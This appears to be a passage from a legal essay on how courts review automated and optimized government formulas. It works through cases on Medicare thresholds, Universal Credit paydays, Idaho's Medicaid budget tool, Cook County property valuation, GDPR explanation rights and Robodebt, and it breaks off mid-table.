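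In 2003 the department identified 123 hospitals that seemed to have done this. Their charges had risen by an average of 70% in two years, while their cost ratios had fallen by only 2%. The department tightened its rules, but its simulations still used data that included the inflated charges. If a simulation overstates future charges, it predicts too many outlier payments, and the threshold comes out too high. Every extra $1,000 on the threshold costs an honest hospital $800 per outlier case.

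A group of 186 hospitals challenged the thresholds for 2004, 2005 and 2006. For 2004, the department had adjusted its figures for about 50 hospitals and did not explain what had happened to the 123. Henderson accepted that courts owe "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency's complex judgments about data, but she sent the 2004 threshold back because the department had produced two different figures within months and never reconciled them. She did not try to calculate the right threshold, and wrote that correcting for more hospitals might or might not have lowered it.

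The hospitals lost on the other two years. For 2005 the department had switched to newer data, half of which still contained inflated charges. It did not correct that half because doing so would have meant estimating the effect on the other half. The court held that using imperfect data is not arbitrary in itself and that agencies have no general duty to use the best data available, though they cannot ignore better data. For 2006 the department added $23,600 to the fixed rate. A comment that the hospitals cited with approval had proposed $24,050, which would have paid them less.

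Two older cases show the limits of this tolerance. In *County of Los Angeles v. Shalala* (1999), the D.C. Circuit rejected the outlier thresholds for 1985 and 1986. The department had used data from before Medicare introduced fixed rates, although it had plenty of newer data showing that outlier payments were falling. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic model of how pollutants spread through the air to classify a chemical as high-risk. The court accepted that a model may fit imperfectly, but found no rational relationship between this one and the chemical's known behavior.

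### A cost curve for 23 states

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned something close to an optimized rule. EPA wanted to cut pollution that drifts from some states into others and forms ozone there. It estimated how much each control measure would cost and how much it would improve air quality downwind. It then looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which further spending would achieve very little, and required every state in the plan to adopt the measures up to that point.

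EPA drew the curve for 23 states. Commenters warned that some states might drop out and that EPA would then have to redo its analysis. Suppose a filter costs $1 million per state and removes 100 tons of pollution in one state but 10 tons in another. Across both states, the cost averages about $18,000 a ton. If the first state leaves, the cost rises to $100,000 a ton, and the filter may no longer be worth requiring.

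EPA replied only with a clause saying that the plan would continue for whichever states remained. Courts then removed 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the challengers while their case continued. The majority held that EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it had never explained why the same measures would still be cost-effective with fewer states.

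Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the commenters had not really raised this objection. She wrote that they "merely criticized" the order in which EPA had made its decisions (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2024). She also argued that EPA had relied largely on national industry data, so losing some states might not have changed the result. FDLI's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, from an institute for food and drug lawyers, criticizes the Court for putting its own view of a technical matter above that of the agency's scientists. The Court also made a technical error in its first published opinion, repeatedly calling the pollutant nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides.

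Barrett may well have been right about the data, but EPA could have settled the question by rerunning its analysis for a smaller group of states. According to Notice & Comment, the Court seemed to assume that ignoring a significant comment makes a decision arbitrary.

The ruling is a particular warning about optimized formulas, because an optimizer chooses all the numbers together. If a court strikes down one tax rate in an optimized schedule, the remaining rates may no longer be the best. A standard clause preserving the rest of the rule would keep those rates in force but would not justify them.

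### What a judge can ask

These cases suggest several questions that a judge could put to an agency without understanding how its optimizer works:

| Question | Case that turned on it | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agency's own figures agree? | *District Hospital Partners* | The agency's report counts 80,000 disabled claimants, but its simulator includes 30,000 |
| Does the data come from the system the formula will govern? | *County of Los Angeles* | The earnings data predates a major benefit reform |
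| Does the model suit the people it is applied to? | *Chemical Manufacturers* | Every simulated parent can find full-time work |
| Does the answer hold if fewer people or places are covered? | *Ohio v. EPA* | The agency optimized for 50 states, but only 30 joined |

The agency would have to do any new calculations. A judge only needs to check whether the agency has an answer and whether its documents support that answer.

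### Two wages in one month

English courts can also strike down a formula because its results are irrational. The best example is *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), in which Lady Justice Rose examined a defect in Universal Credit for the Court of Appeal.

Danielle Johnson, a single mother, worked in a school canteen for £472 a month, paid on the last working day of the month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her monthly assessment periods began on the last day of a month. The regulations count the wages a claimant receives in each period. In 2018, the last working day of March was the 29th, because the 30th was Good Friday and the 31st was a Saturday. Someone with Johnson's dates therefore received wages on 28 February and 29 March, both in the same period, and none in the next.

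It might seem that a low award one month and a high one the next would balance out. They did not, because a claimant could use only one work allowance in the period with two wages and had no wages to set the other against. The allowance was then £192 a month and the withdrawal rate 63%. With a maximum award of £950, roughly Johnson's, the formula gives:

| Wages received | First period | Second period | Total |
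|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £773.60 | £773.60 | £1,547.20 |
| Two, then none | £476.24 | £950.00 | £1,426.24 |

Each early payday of this kind cost her £120.96, or 63% of the lost allowance. This happened four times in 2018, costing her about £484 in total. Johnson told the court she was losing about £500 a year.

In three sample periods, Johnson's award was £386.80 when the system counted two wages, £849.92 when it counted one and £916.08 when it counted none. These swings also pushed her into overdraft, and she paid bank charges. Another claimant, Katie Stewart, started asking employers about their paydays before she applied for jobs. Claimants could not get better assessment dates by starting a new claim straight away, because a new claim within six months kept the old dates.

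The lower court had held that the regulations allowed wages to be moved to the month they belonged to, and that the department was misreading the regulations. Rose disagreed, because many claimants receive bonuses, lump sums or irregular pay, and the wording was meant to let a computer calculate millions of awards without deciding which month each payment was for. But she then asked whether it was rational to leave this particular problem unsolved.

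The government accepted that the effect on the claimants was arbitrary, but argued that a system on this scale needs clear lines and automatic calculation. The software had already cost £1.3 billion. One official thought that changing it would cost hundreds of millions of pounds more, and another put the minimum at £7.35 million. Correcting an award by hand would take about an hour and a half.

Rose was not persuaded, because bank holidays are known years ahead and the software could surely detect two similar wages in one period. The regulations already contained exceptions for other groups, and in 2012 officials had told the minister that the system might flag large changes in earnings for investigation. The defect affected many tens of thousands of people, possibly 85,000, and discouraged them from working, although Universal Credit was meant to encourage work. She concluded that no reasonable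 minister would have refused to fix the defect, but she left the minister to decide how.

In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers calls the problem an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. The title comes from Rose's remark that the department had made many earlier changes to the regulations without fatally upsetting the computer.

### Sixteen hours a week, paid every four weeks

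A year later the same court rejected a claim that looked even stronger. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. The government caps a household's total benefits, but lifts the cap for anyone who earns at least 16 hours' pay a week at the minimum wage. It converts this to a monthly threshold, which was £569.23.

Pantellerisco earned exactly enough over a year to avoid the benefit cap, but her employer paid her every four weeks. In 11 months out of 12 she therefore received £525.44, which was £43.79 too little. The cap then reduced her benefit by about £490 a month, which is about as much as Johnson lost in a year.

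The High Court judge followed *Johnson* and ruled for Pantellerisco, but Lord Justice Underhill overturned that decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). He explained that courts are cautious about social and economic policy, especially when both houses of Parliament have approved the regulations. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, as the system expected, and her problem arose only from a quirk of the banking calendar. Pantellerisco's problem came from two basic features of the system, monthly assessment and counting only the money a claimant has received.

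Her lawyers suggested going back to a test based on hours worked, which the government had deliberately abandoned. The other option was to treat her as having received wages that her employer had not yet paid. Officials feared this would make the system less reliable, and Underhill thought the court could not dismiss that risk. It did not matter that nobody in the department seemed to have foreseen the problem, since a complex scheme does not have to be perfect. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in August 2022, according to *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that brought the case.

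The distinction makes sense as a limit on what judges should redesign, but it does little for someone who loses £490 a month because of how often she is paid. An agency might find it harder to use the same defense for an optimized formula, because it could add a constraint, such as a limit on what anyone can lose by missing a threshold by a few pounds, and run the search again. That would be much closer to the simple repair in *Johnson*. But the new run might also change everyone else's amounts, and the agency could then argue that the court was asking it to rewrite the whole scheme.

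### What an official must find out before signing

English courts also ask whether officials knew enough to make a decision. The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools. The education minister doubted that it could select pupils in time and ordered it to follow the previous council's plan to end selection. Teachers had threatened not to help, but the minister had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

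Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI recommendations, and that they should look into whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as into the facts of the case. Britain's new data protection safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved, so the older duty could fill part of the gap.

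The duty to gather enough information before deciding is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important it is to know whether it works.

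Huq writes about decisions in individual cases, but the argument applies at least as well to a minister who adopts an optimized formula. Courts expect officials with wider discretion to be better informed, and a minister has wide discretion in setting a withdrawal rate. If she approved a rate of 58% without asking whether anyone had tested the simulator on part-time workers, a claimant would have a reasonable case, though one competent memo on the tests would probably defeat it.

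### Small groups and equality law

Maximizing an average can cause heavy losses for a few people. Suppose a new schedule gives 990,000 households £5 more a month each and takes £400 a month from each of the other 10,000. The average household gains 95p a month.

Whether equality law can help the 10,000 households that lose depends on who they are. In Britain, a rule that applies to everyone may still be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as disability, at a particular disadvantage and the government cannot justify it. If 200,000 of the million households include a disabled person, and 7,000 of these lose, then households with a disabled person are about nine times as likely to lose as the others, and the government would need a strong justification for the formula.

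The people a formula harms may not belong to a recognizable group. In *Johnson*, the government argued that neither women nor parents were especially likely to have the paydays that caused the problem. The claimants had to describe themselves as people "paid monthly wages on a non-fixed monthly date", and the court decided the case without ruling on whether human rights law protects such a group. An optimizer that uses hundreds of facts could easily harm people who share only an unusual combination of them. Their best argument would be that the result is irrational, which is hard to prove.

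British public bodies must also consider the effects on equality before they act. In *Johnson*, the lower court found that the government had done so. But in *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An agency that uses an optimizer can check for bias with little extra work by breaking down the gains and losses by group before it adopts the formula.

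The US Constitution gives less protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), people who claim racial discrimination under it have had to show that the government intended to discriminate, not just that its action had unequal effects. Courts uphold ordinary economic distinctions for almost any rational reason. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's limit of $250 a month on family welfare payments, although it left large families with less per child. A formula that put most of its losses on large families would probably survive a constitutional challenge too, even if a court found the agency's explanation arbitrary.

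### Cases that stop before the formula

Congress can bar courts from reviewing particular figures. It did so for the estimates that Medicare uses to divide money among hospitals that treat many poor or uninsured patients. Tampa General Hospital objected that the department had used data from March 2013 instead of April, and argued that it was challenging only the data, not the estimate. In 2016 Judge Thomas Griffith held that the bar covered the data as well, since a court could not review the data without also reviewing the estimate. If Congress barred review of a benefit formula, an agency could use the same reasoning to shield its simulator, and perhaps its objective function, from review.

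In federal court, challengers also need standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and that the court can remedy. People whom a formula leaves out can find this hard to show. In *Department of Education v. Brown* (2023), two borrowers sued because the government had not consulted the public on its plan to cancel student debt. One would have received nothing under the plan, and the other only half the maximum. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, because the plan had not caused their lack of relief under some other program that the government might have adopted. A claimant whose benefit an optimizer has cut has a much stronger case for standing, but a taxpayer whose only complaint is that the formula pays other people too much generally cannot sue.

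The Anti-Injunction Act also bars lawsuits whose purpose is to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax. Someone who objects to an optimized tax rate would normally have to pay the tax and sue for a refund, or wait until the IRS claimed that she owed more and then go to the US Tax Court. *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021) concerned an IRS rule that required taxpayers and their advisers to report certain insurance arrangements or face penalties. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed an adviser to sue before breaking the rule, because the suit challenged the reporting requirement and not a tax. Under that decision, companies could immediately challenge an order to supply data for a tax optimizer, but they would normally have to wait to challenge the rate it produced.

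### What a successful challenger gets

A US court that finds a rule unlawful normally sets it aside, but it can instead send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force meanwhile, as in *Rodway*. Judges weigh how serious the error is against the disruption that setting the rule aside would cause. For a benefit formula the disruption could be severe, because the previous formula might come back into force and families who had gained under the new one would lose those gains. Courts also haven't settled how far one ruling can protect people who did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the parties need, but left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a rule for everyone.

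Sending a formula back to the agency may achieve very little. After *District Hospital Partners*, the health department published a fuller explanation of its 2004 threshold in the Federal Register (2016). It refused to recalculate the figure, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Outliers*. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the other thresholds before it but again found the explanations for 2004 to 2006 inadequate. The department responded with another explanation, CMS's *Medicare Program; Explanation of Federal Fiscal Year (FY) 2004, 2005, and 2006* (2019). Hospitals sued again in 2021, about 17 years after the first of the disputed thresholds took effect (complaint on Docket Alarm, 2021).

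People who challenge a formula have a harder time getting money for past losses than getting a better explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow claims for damages, but in *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a court can order the federal government to pay money that a statute already entitles someone to. For state benefits, however, federal courts can generally order the state to follow federal law from now on, but not to pay benefits it wrongly withheld, under *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974).

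Johnson's victory also mainly affected future payments. The judgment set no deadline for changing the rules, as a minister pointed out in an answer published on the website Parallel Parliament. On 20 October 2020, four months after the ruling, the government put forward new regulations that would let it move the second wage into another assessment period. Asked that December about compensation for money already lost, it replied in *Universal Credit* that the new rules would deal with such cases "in future".

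One claimant got older decisions reopened. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four awards from 2020 as unlawful and told the government to decide them again. Two of the four predated the *Johnson* judgment.

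## How one person can challenge the amount

People who think a formula has underpaid them usually ask the agency to review the amount, and few ever challenge the formula in court. The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's property without "due process of law". Since 1970 the Supreme Court has counted a benefit as property if a statute entitles the person to it.

### Notice and a hearing

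New York City used to stop a family's welfare payments first and offer a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, since a family with no other income may go hungry while it waits. The city also had to send a notice detailing its reasons. At the hearing, recipients could speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one.

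The US Supreme Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and officials concluded from it and from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court refused, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, medical reports usually settle such cases, and Eldridge could reply in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later. Courts now weigh three factors to decide how much procedure a person is due:

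- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far a better one would help
- what the better procedure would cost the government

Suppose a benefit has a maximum of $1,000 a month, a work allowance of $520 and a withdrawal rate of 58%. A woman who earns $1,200 should get $605.60, but if her employer's payroll feed reports $1,400 by mistake, she gets $489.60. If her letter gives only the total, she has to guess why she is $116 short. If it also shows the earnings figure and the calculation, she can quickly find the error. Printing the calculation costs very little because the software has already done it. All three factors therefore favor including these details in the letter.

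The answer is less clear for an opaque model. The agency can still list the facts it used, and she can still correct the $1,400. But she cannot tell which of several hundred facts affected the amount, so she does not know which are worth disputing. The risk of a mistake is higher than with a published formula, and the remedy, perhaps a fresh assessment by a person, costs more.

US privacy law gives some extra protection against bad data. When a federal agency compares its records with another agency's by computer, it generally cannot cut someone's benefit because of a mismatch until it has verified the information and given them a chance to reply.

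This kind of hearing covers the facts of her own case, and she has no constitutional right to a hearing on the 58%. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and an owner claimed a right to be heard first. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the claim, writing that when a rule affects many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it. *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) applied similar reasoning to food stamps. The benefit formula had excluded 20% of earnings, and Congress reduced that to 18%. Massachusetts sent recipients a general notice without their new benefit amounts, and the Supreme Court found the notice sufficient. Federal Medicaid rules also let a state refuse a hearing when the only issue is a law that automatically changes people's benefits.

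### The Idaho budget tool

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court examined the method as well as the letters. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. The state's Department of Health and Welfare sets each person's yearly budget, and in 2011 it sent letters reducing many of them. The lawsuit alleged cuts of as much as 40%, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. When people asked how the department had calculated the cuts, it called the formula a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented them, gives the same account in its *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

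The formula turned out to be fairly simple. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), by Judge B. Lynn Winmill, describes how it worked. An assessor visited the participant and a relative or guardian, then filled in a form of about six pages about things like mobility, eating and using the toilet. Each answer had a dollar value. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The result was $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

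This is the form of a linear regression, a statistical method that finds the dollar values that best reproduce past figures. A regression is itself a small optimization whose objective function is usually the total squared gap between the formula's predictions and the real data. The Idaho analysts used records of earlier participants' needs and of the claims Medicaid had paid for them. A formula built this way can match past spending closely without accurately reflecting what people need. If the state had underpaid a certain group before, it would tend to underpay that group again by using the formula.

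The records were also in poor condition. The department started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nobody in its systems. Others had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733. Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample had gone unused, but that figure matches only the roughly 2,200 records left after the department threw out the first 1,300. Of the original 3,512, 79% went unused.

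The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. Winmill thought so many known errors were a sign of others nobody had found. A large sample also does not help if the missing records differ from the rest. The department's own analyst found far too few records from the area around Caldwell, in the west of the state, apparently because of a change in record-keeping there.

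Officials themselves estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was adequate. The department had previously offered a step called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. Before the department abolished it, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with obviously low budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so this is not the tool's general error rate, but it is a very bad sign. The department knew the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it, and had never counted how many people received too little. A manager said lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the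 lawsuit.

### Why an appeal did not work

Because the tool was so unreliable, people needed a good way to correct its mistakes. An appeal began with an informal review by one of two managers, who could raise the budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined those words, so the managers used their own judgment, and they did not give reasons when they refused. If the dispute reached a hearing, the hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.

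Participants were also expected to have help that many lacked. The US District Court for the District of Idaho counted 859 who had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped with appeals, said most of her clients could not read the notice by themselves. Preparing a case took many hours, and the hearing alone usually took two to four. The department did not specifically pay anyone for this work. When asked how the department made sure that people without a helper could appeal, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

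Assessors scored participants' abilities and behavior in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto three worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared losing sales and did not want people to learn the answers in advance. Winmill weighed the three *Mathews* factors and found that the risk of uncorrected mistakes outweighed the publisher's concerns. The department could protect the publisher by releasing only the scoring pages and having the hearing officer keep them confidential.

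### What the court ordered

Winmill held that the tool's unreliability itself breached due process, since it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. In the Arkansas home-care case, by contrast, the state's fault had been its failure to consult the public. Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to open up the scoring booklet for appeals
- to find each participant a competent helper before it confirmed a cut
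- to define "health and safety"
- to improve the tool and test it regularly

He also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice. It would have let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" an improvement, for example in a man's ability to dress himself, without disclosing that she had relied entirely on someone else's word. The man would not have known about that source, so he could not have disputed it.

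However, Winmill dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budgets discriminated against people with developmental disabilities, and he refused to hold that Idaho must ignore its budget limits. He wrote that he was not requiring perfection. In June 2016 he entered a further judgment, agreed to by both sides, that opened the budget methods to the public. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also rules out two exemptions in the state's public records law, one of them for trade secrets.

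K.C. could not have discovered the main fault from an explanation of her own budget alone. The explanation would have shown that her age reduced her budget by $3,190.68, and she could have checked the addition. But to find out whether that figure was sensible, she would have needed the 733 records, the 2,779 missing records and a statistician. Both sides in the lawsuit had experts, who still disagreed about how to repair the tool.

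### Ten years without a replacement

The parties settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to replace the tool and aimed to finish in about two years. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped evaluate the scale, but nobody seems to have asked whether participants would be allowed to see the manual.

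Idaho's department was willing to share the manual, but the publisher refused. According to the ACLU of Idaho, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled in August 2023 that hiding the manual from people throughout the process, even during appeals, "defies logic". Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that the state had to make the manual available to people who needed it for an appeal or find another supplier. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

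By that time the department had missed a June 2022 court deadline. Federal officials had told it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a while as a condition of pandemic funding, and it had decided on its own to postpone the new one. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for the delay, though he called the question close, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

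In January 2026 the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare as "back to square one". The department has since listed a final recommendation for an assessment tool (February 2026) and information about a pilot (October). The old tool has stayed in use with safeguards. Under the terms in the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each participant keeps the highest budget she has had since July 2011, and Medicaid pays trained helpers to assist with appeals. Unlike the households in *Rodway*, the Idaho plaintiffs got money as well as better procedure, because the court froze the cuts before anyone had fixed the formula.

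### A house valued by hundreds of small trees

Automated valuation raises the same problem in property tax. The tax on a house depends on its value, but only a few houses are sold in any year, so assessors use models to estimate the value of the rest.

The assessor of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, publishes the code and data for its residential model online. The model, a type called gradient-boosted trees, is fitted to several years of sales and uses facts such as a home's size, age and location. Suppose it starts by giving every house the average price of $300,000. The first tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, might add $40,000 for large houses in certain neighborhoods and subtract $25,000 for small ones elsewhere. Each of the hundreds of trees that follow corrects part of the error left by the trees before it. The model then applies the same trees to houses that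 have not been sold. Staff review the results before the office sends notices.

Even with all this published, the model is still opaque, because no owner could work through hundreds of decision trees by hand. It is also self-updating, because the office trains it again on newer sales. The office tries to make up for this by calculating how much each feature added to or subtracted from a home's estimate, and by identifying the sales that the model treated as most similar.

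A Cook County homeowner can appeal her assessment without understanding the formula behind it. She has about a month after her notice to ask the assessor for a lower value. She might show that the record of her house is wrong, that similar houses nearby have lower assessments, or that she recently bought the house for less than the estimate. If the assessor refuses, she can go to the county's Board of Review, and after that to a state appeal board or a court. Illinois multiplies a home's assessed value, which is 10% of its market value in Cook County, by a factor of about 3 before the local tax rate is applied. At a rate of 7%, an estimate that is $30,000 too high costs her about $630 a year.

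Her best evidence is the price, which does not depend on the model. An opaque model is much less of a threat to taxpayers when they can check its result against something else, as KM could check his care budget against the cost of the services he needed. The woman with the $605.60 benefit cannot do this, because nothing outside the formula determines what her benefit should be.

Dutch law puts more weight on the valuation method. Dutch municipalities value every property each year, and several taxes depend on the result. In August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court applied the principle of the AERIUS ruling on nitrogen permits to an owner's objection to one of these valuations. An owner who wants to check a wholly or partly automated valuation must be able to see and verify the choices, data and assumptions behind it, so that it is not a "black box" to her.

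The Dutch duty does not necessarily cover source code, and a municipality could meet much of it by showing the owner which sales it used and how it adjusted for differences between those houses and hers. Cook County's approach is more useful to a programmer, but an owner who cannot program might well prefer the Dutch explanation. If a published formula is applied mechanically, the Dutch ruling would give a taxpayer little beyond the figures used in the calculation. The ruling deals with choices made in valuing a property, so it would not obviously entitle a taxpayer to the reasons for a rate set by lawmakers.

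### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people get a copy of the data an organization holds about them. If the organization uses that data to make a fully automated decision covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A benefits or tax agency would normally rely on the last exception.

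The EU's Court of Justice has read both articles broadly in cases about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the legal duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the bank, which lacked the information SCHUFA held. The same gap could arise if an agency nearly always paid the care budget that a contractor's model suggested.

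The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated mathematical formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet did not have to disclose its algorithm. It might be enough to tell her how different facts about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets, so Idaho's first answer to its Medicaid participants would have failed in the EU.

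This explanation is narrower than the release of BOSCO's source code, which Spain's Supreme Court ordered under transparency law, but it is more useful to most claimants. An agency can explain a 58% withdrawal rate well by telling a claimant, "If you had earned $100 less, you would have received $58 more." An agency using an opaque model can offer similar comparisons for one fact at a time, but the effect of each fact may depend on all the others.

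The wording of Article 22 fits a published formula that a computer applies to someone's earnings, with no official involved, as well as it fits a trained model. An agency might object that lawmakers made the decision and the computer only did the sum, but the court's broad view of a "decision" in SCHUFA makes this hard to argue. The court does not appear to have ruled on a benefit formula. Even if Article 22 applies, the official who reviews the case must use the same formula, so she can correct the earnings but not the rate. "The logic involved" covers how the agency used the claimant's data, not why parliament chose 58%.

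### Britain's Article 22C

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organizations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. But under Article 22C, they must give anyone subject to a significant automated decision information about it, a chance to put their case, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result.

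These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, however simple the calculation, so they seem to cover a Universal Credit award that a computer works out from payroll data. Claimants could already ask the department to reconsider an award and then appeal to an independent tribunal, so the new article adds less for them than for someone turned down by a bank's software.

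Asking an official to check her award would not have helped Danielle Johnson, a school canteen worker who lost about £500 a year because her wages sometimes arrived a day or two early. The official would have found that the computer had followed the regulations. The Court of Appeal found the same, and ruled for her only because the regulations themselves were irrational.

### When 500 people win

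Suppose an optimizer runs on old rent figures, and the resulting formula underpays 10,000 people by $50 a month. Together they lose $6 million a year. If 5% of them appeal and win, the agency repays 500 people $600 each, or $300,000 in total. The other 9,500 are still underpaid by $5.7 million.

Even 5% may be too high. Most of the 10,000 would be unable to notice the error, because their letters would contain correct earnings and correct arithmetic. The tribunal might have no power to depart from the formula. Many would also decide that $600 a year was not worth the hours Klossner described, and those who went ahead would tend to have a capable relative or a patient adviser.

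Where local governments fix the total they want to raise from property tax, one owner's successful appeal moves part of her bill to the other owners. If ten owners of identical $300,000 houses share a bill of $10,000, each pays $1,000. If one of them gets her value cut to $240,000, she pays $816 and each of the other nine pays $1,020. In 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that Cook County's previous valuation system overtaxed cheaper homes, and that appeals had widened the gap because owners in wealthier areas used them more.

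Counting appeals can still help an agency detect a faulty formula. When Idaho's reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they looked at, the department could have checked a random sample of the unchallenged budgets, but it abolished the reviews instead. The injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review. By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had done more than $400,000 worth of work to reach that point, which no participant could sensibly have paid for just to correct her own budget.

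## What went wrong in automated welfare systems

Australia's welfare appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected the method behind Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using the method on everyone else until 2019. Neither Robodebt nor the other well-known failures of automated welfare used an optimizer, and several of their rules were simple enough to apply by hand. They are still relevant because each repeated one mistake across thousands of cases, and the usual legal checks took years to stop it. Australia's newest systems, which compute budgets for aged care and disability support, come closer to the formulas an optimizer would produce.

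### Robodebt

Australian claimants report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office's records cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and compared the result with the claimant's reports. If the two differed, the department asked the claimant to explain, and it raised a debt against anyone who didn't send enough information. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how the department then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

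Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit has an allowance of $100 and a withdrawal rate of 50%. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while claiming.

| Part of the year | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | $1,000 | Not claiming | $500 | Not claiming |
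| Last 13 fortnights | $0 | $600 | $500 | $400 |

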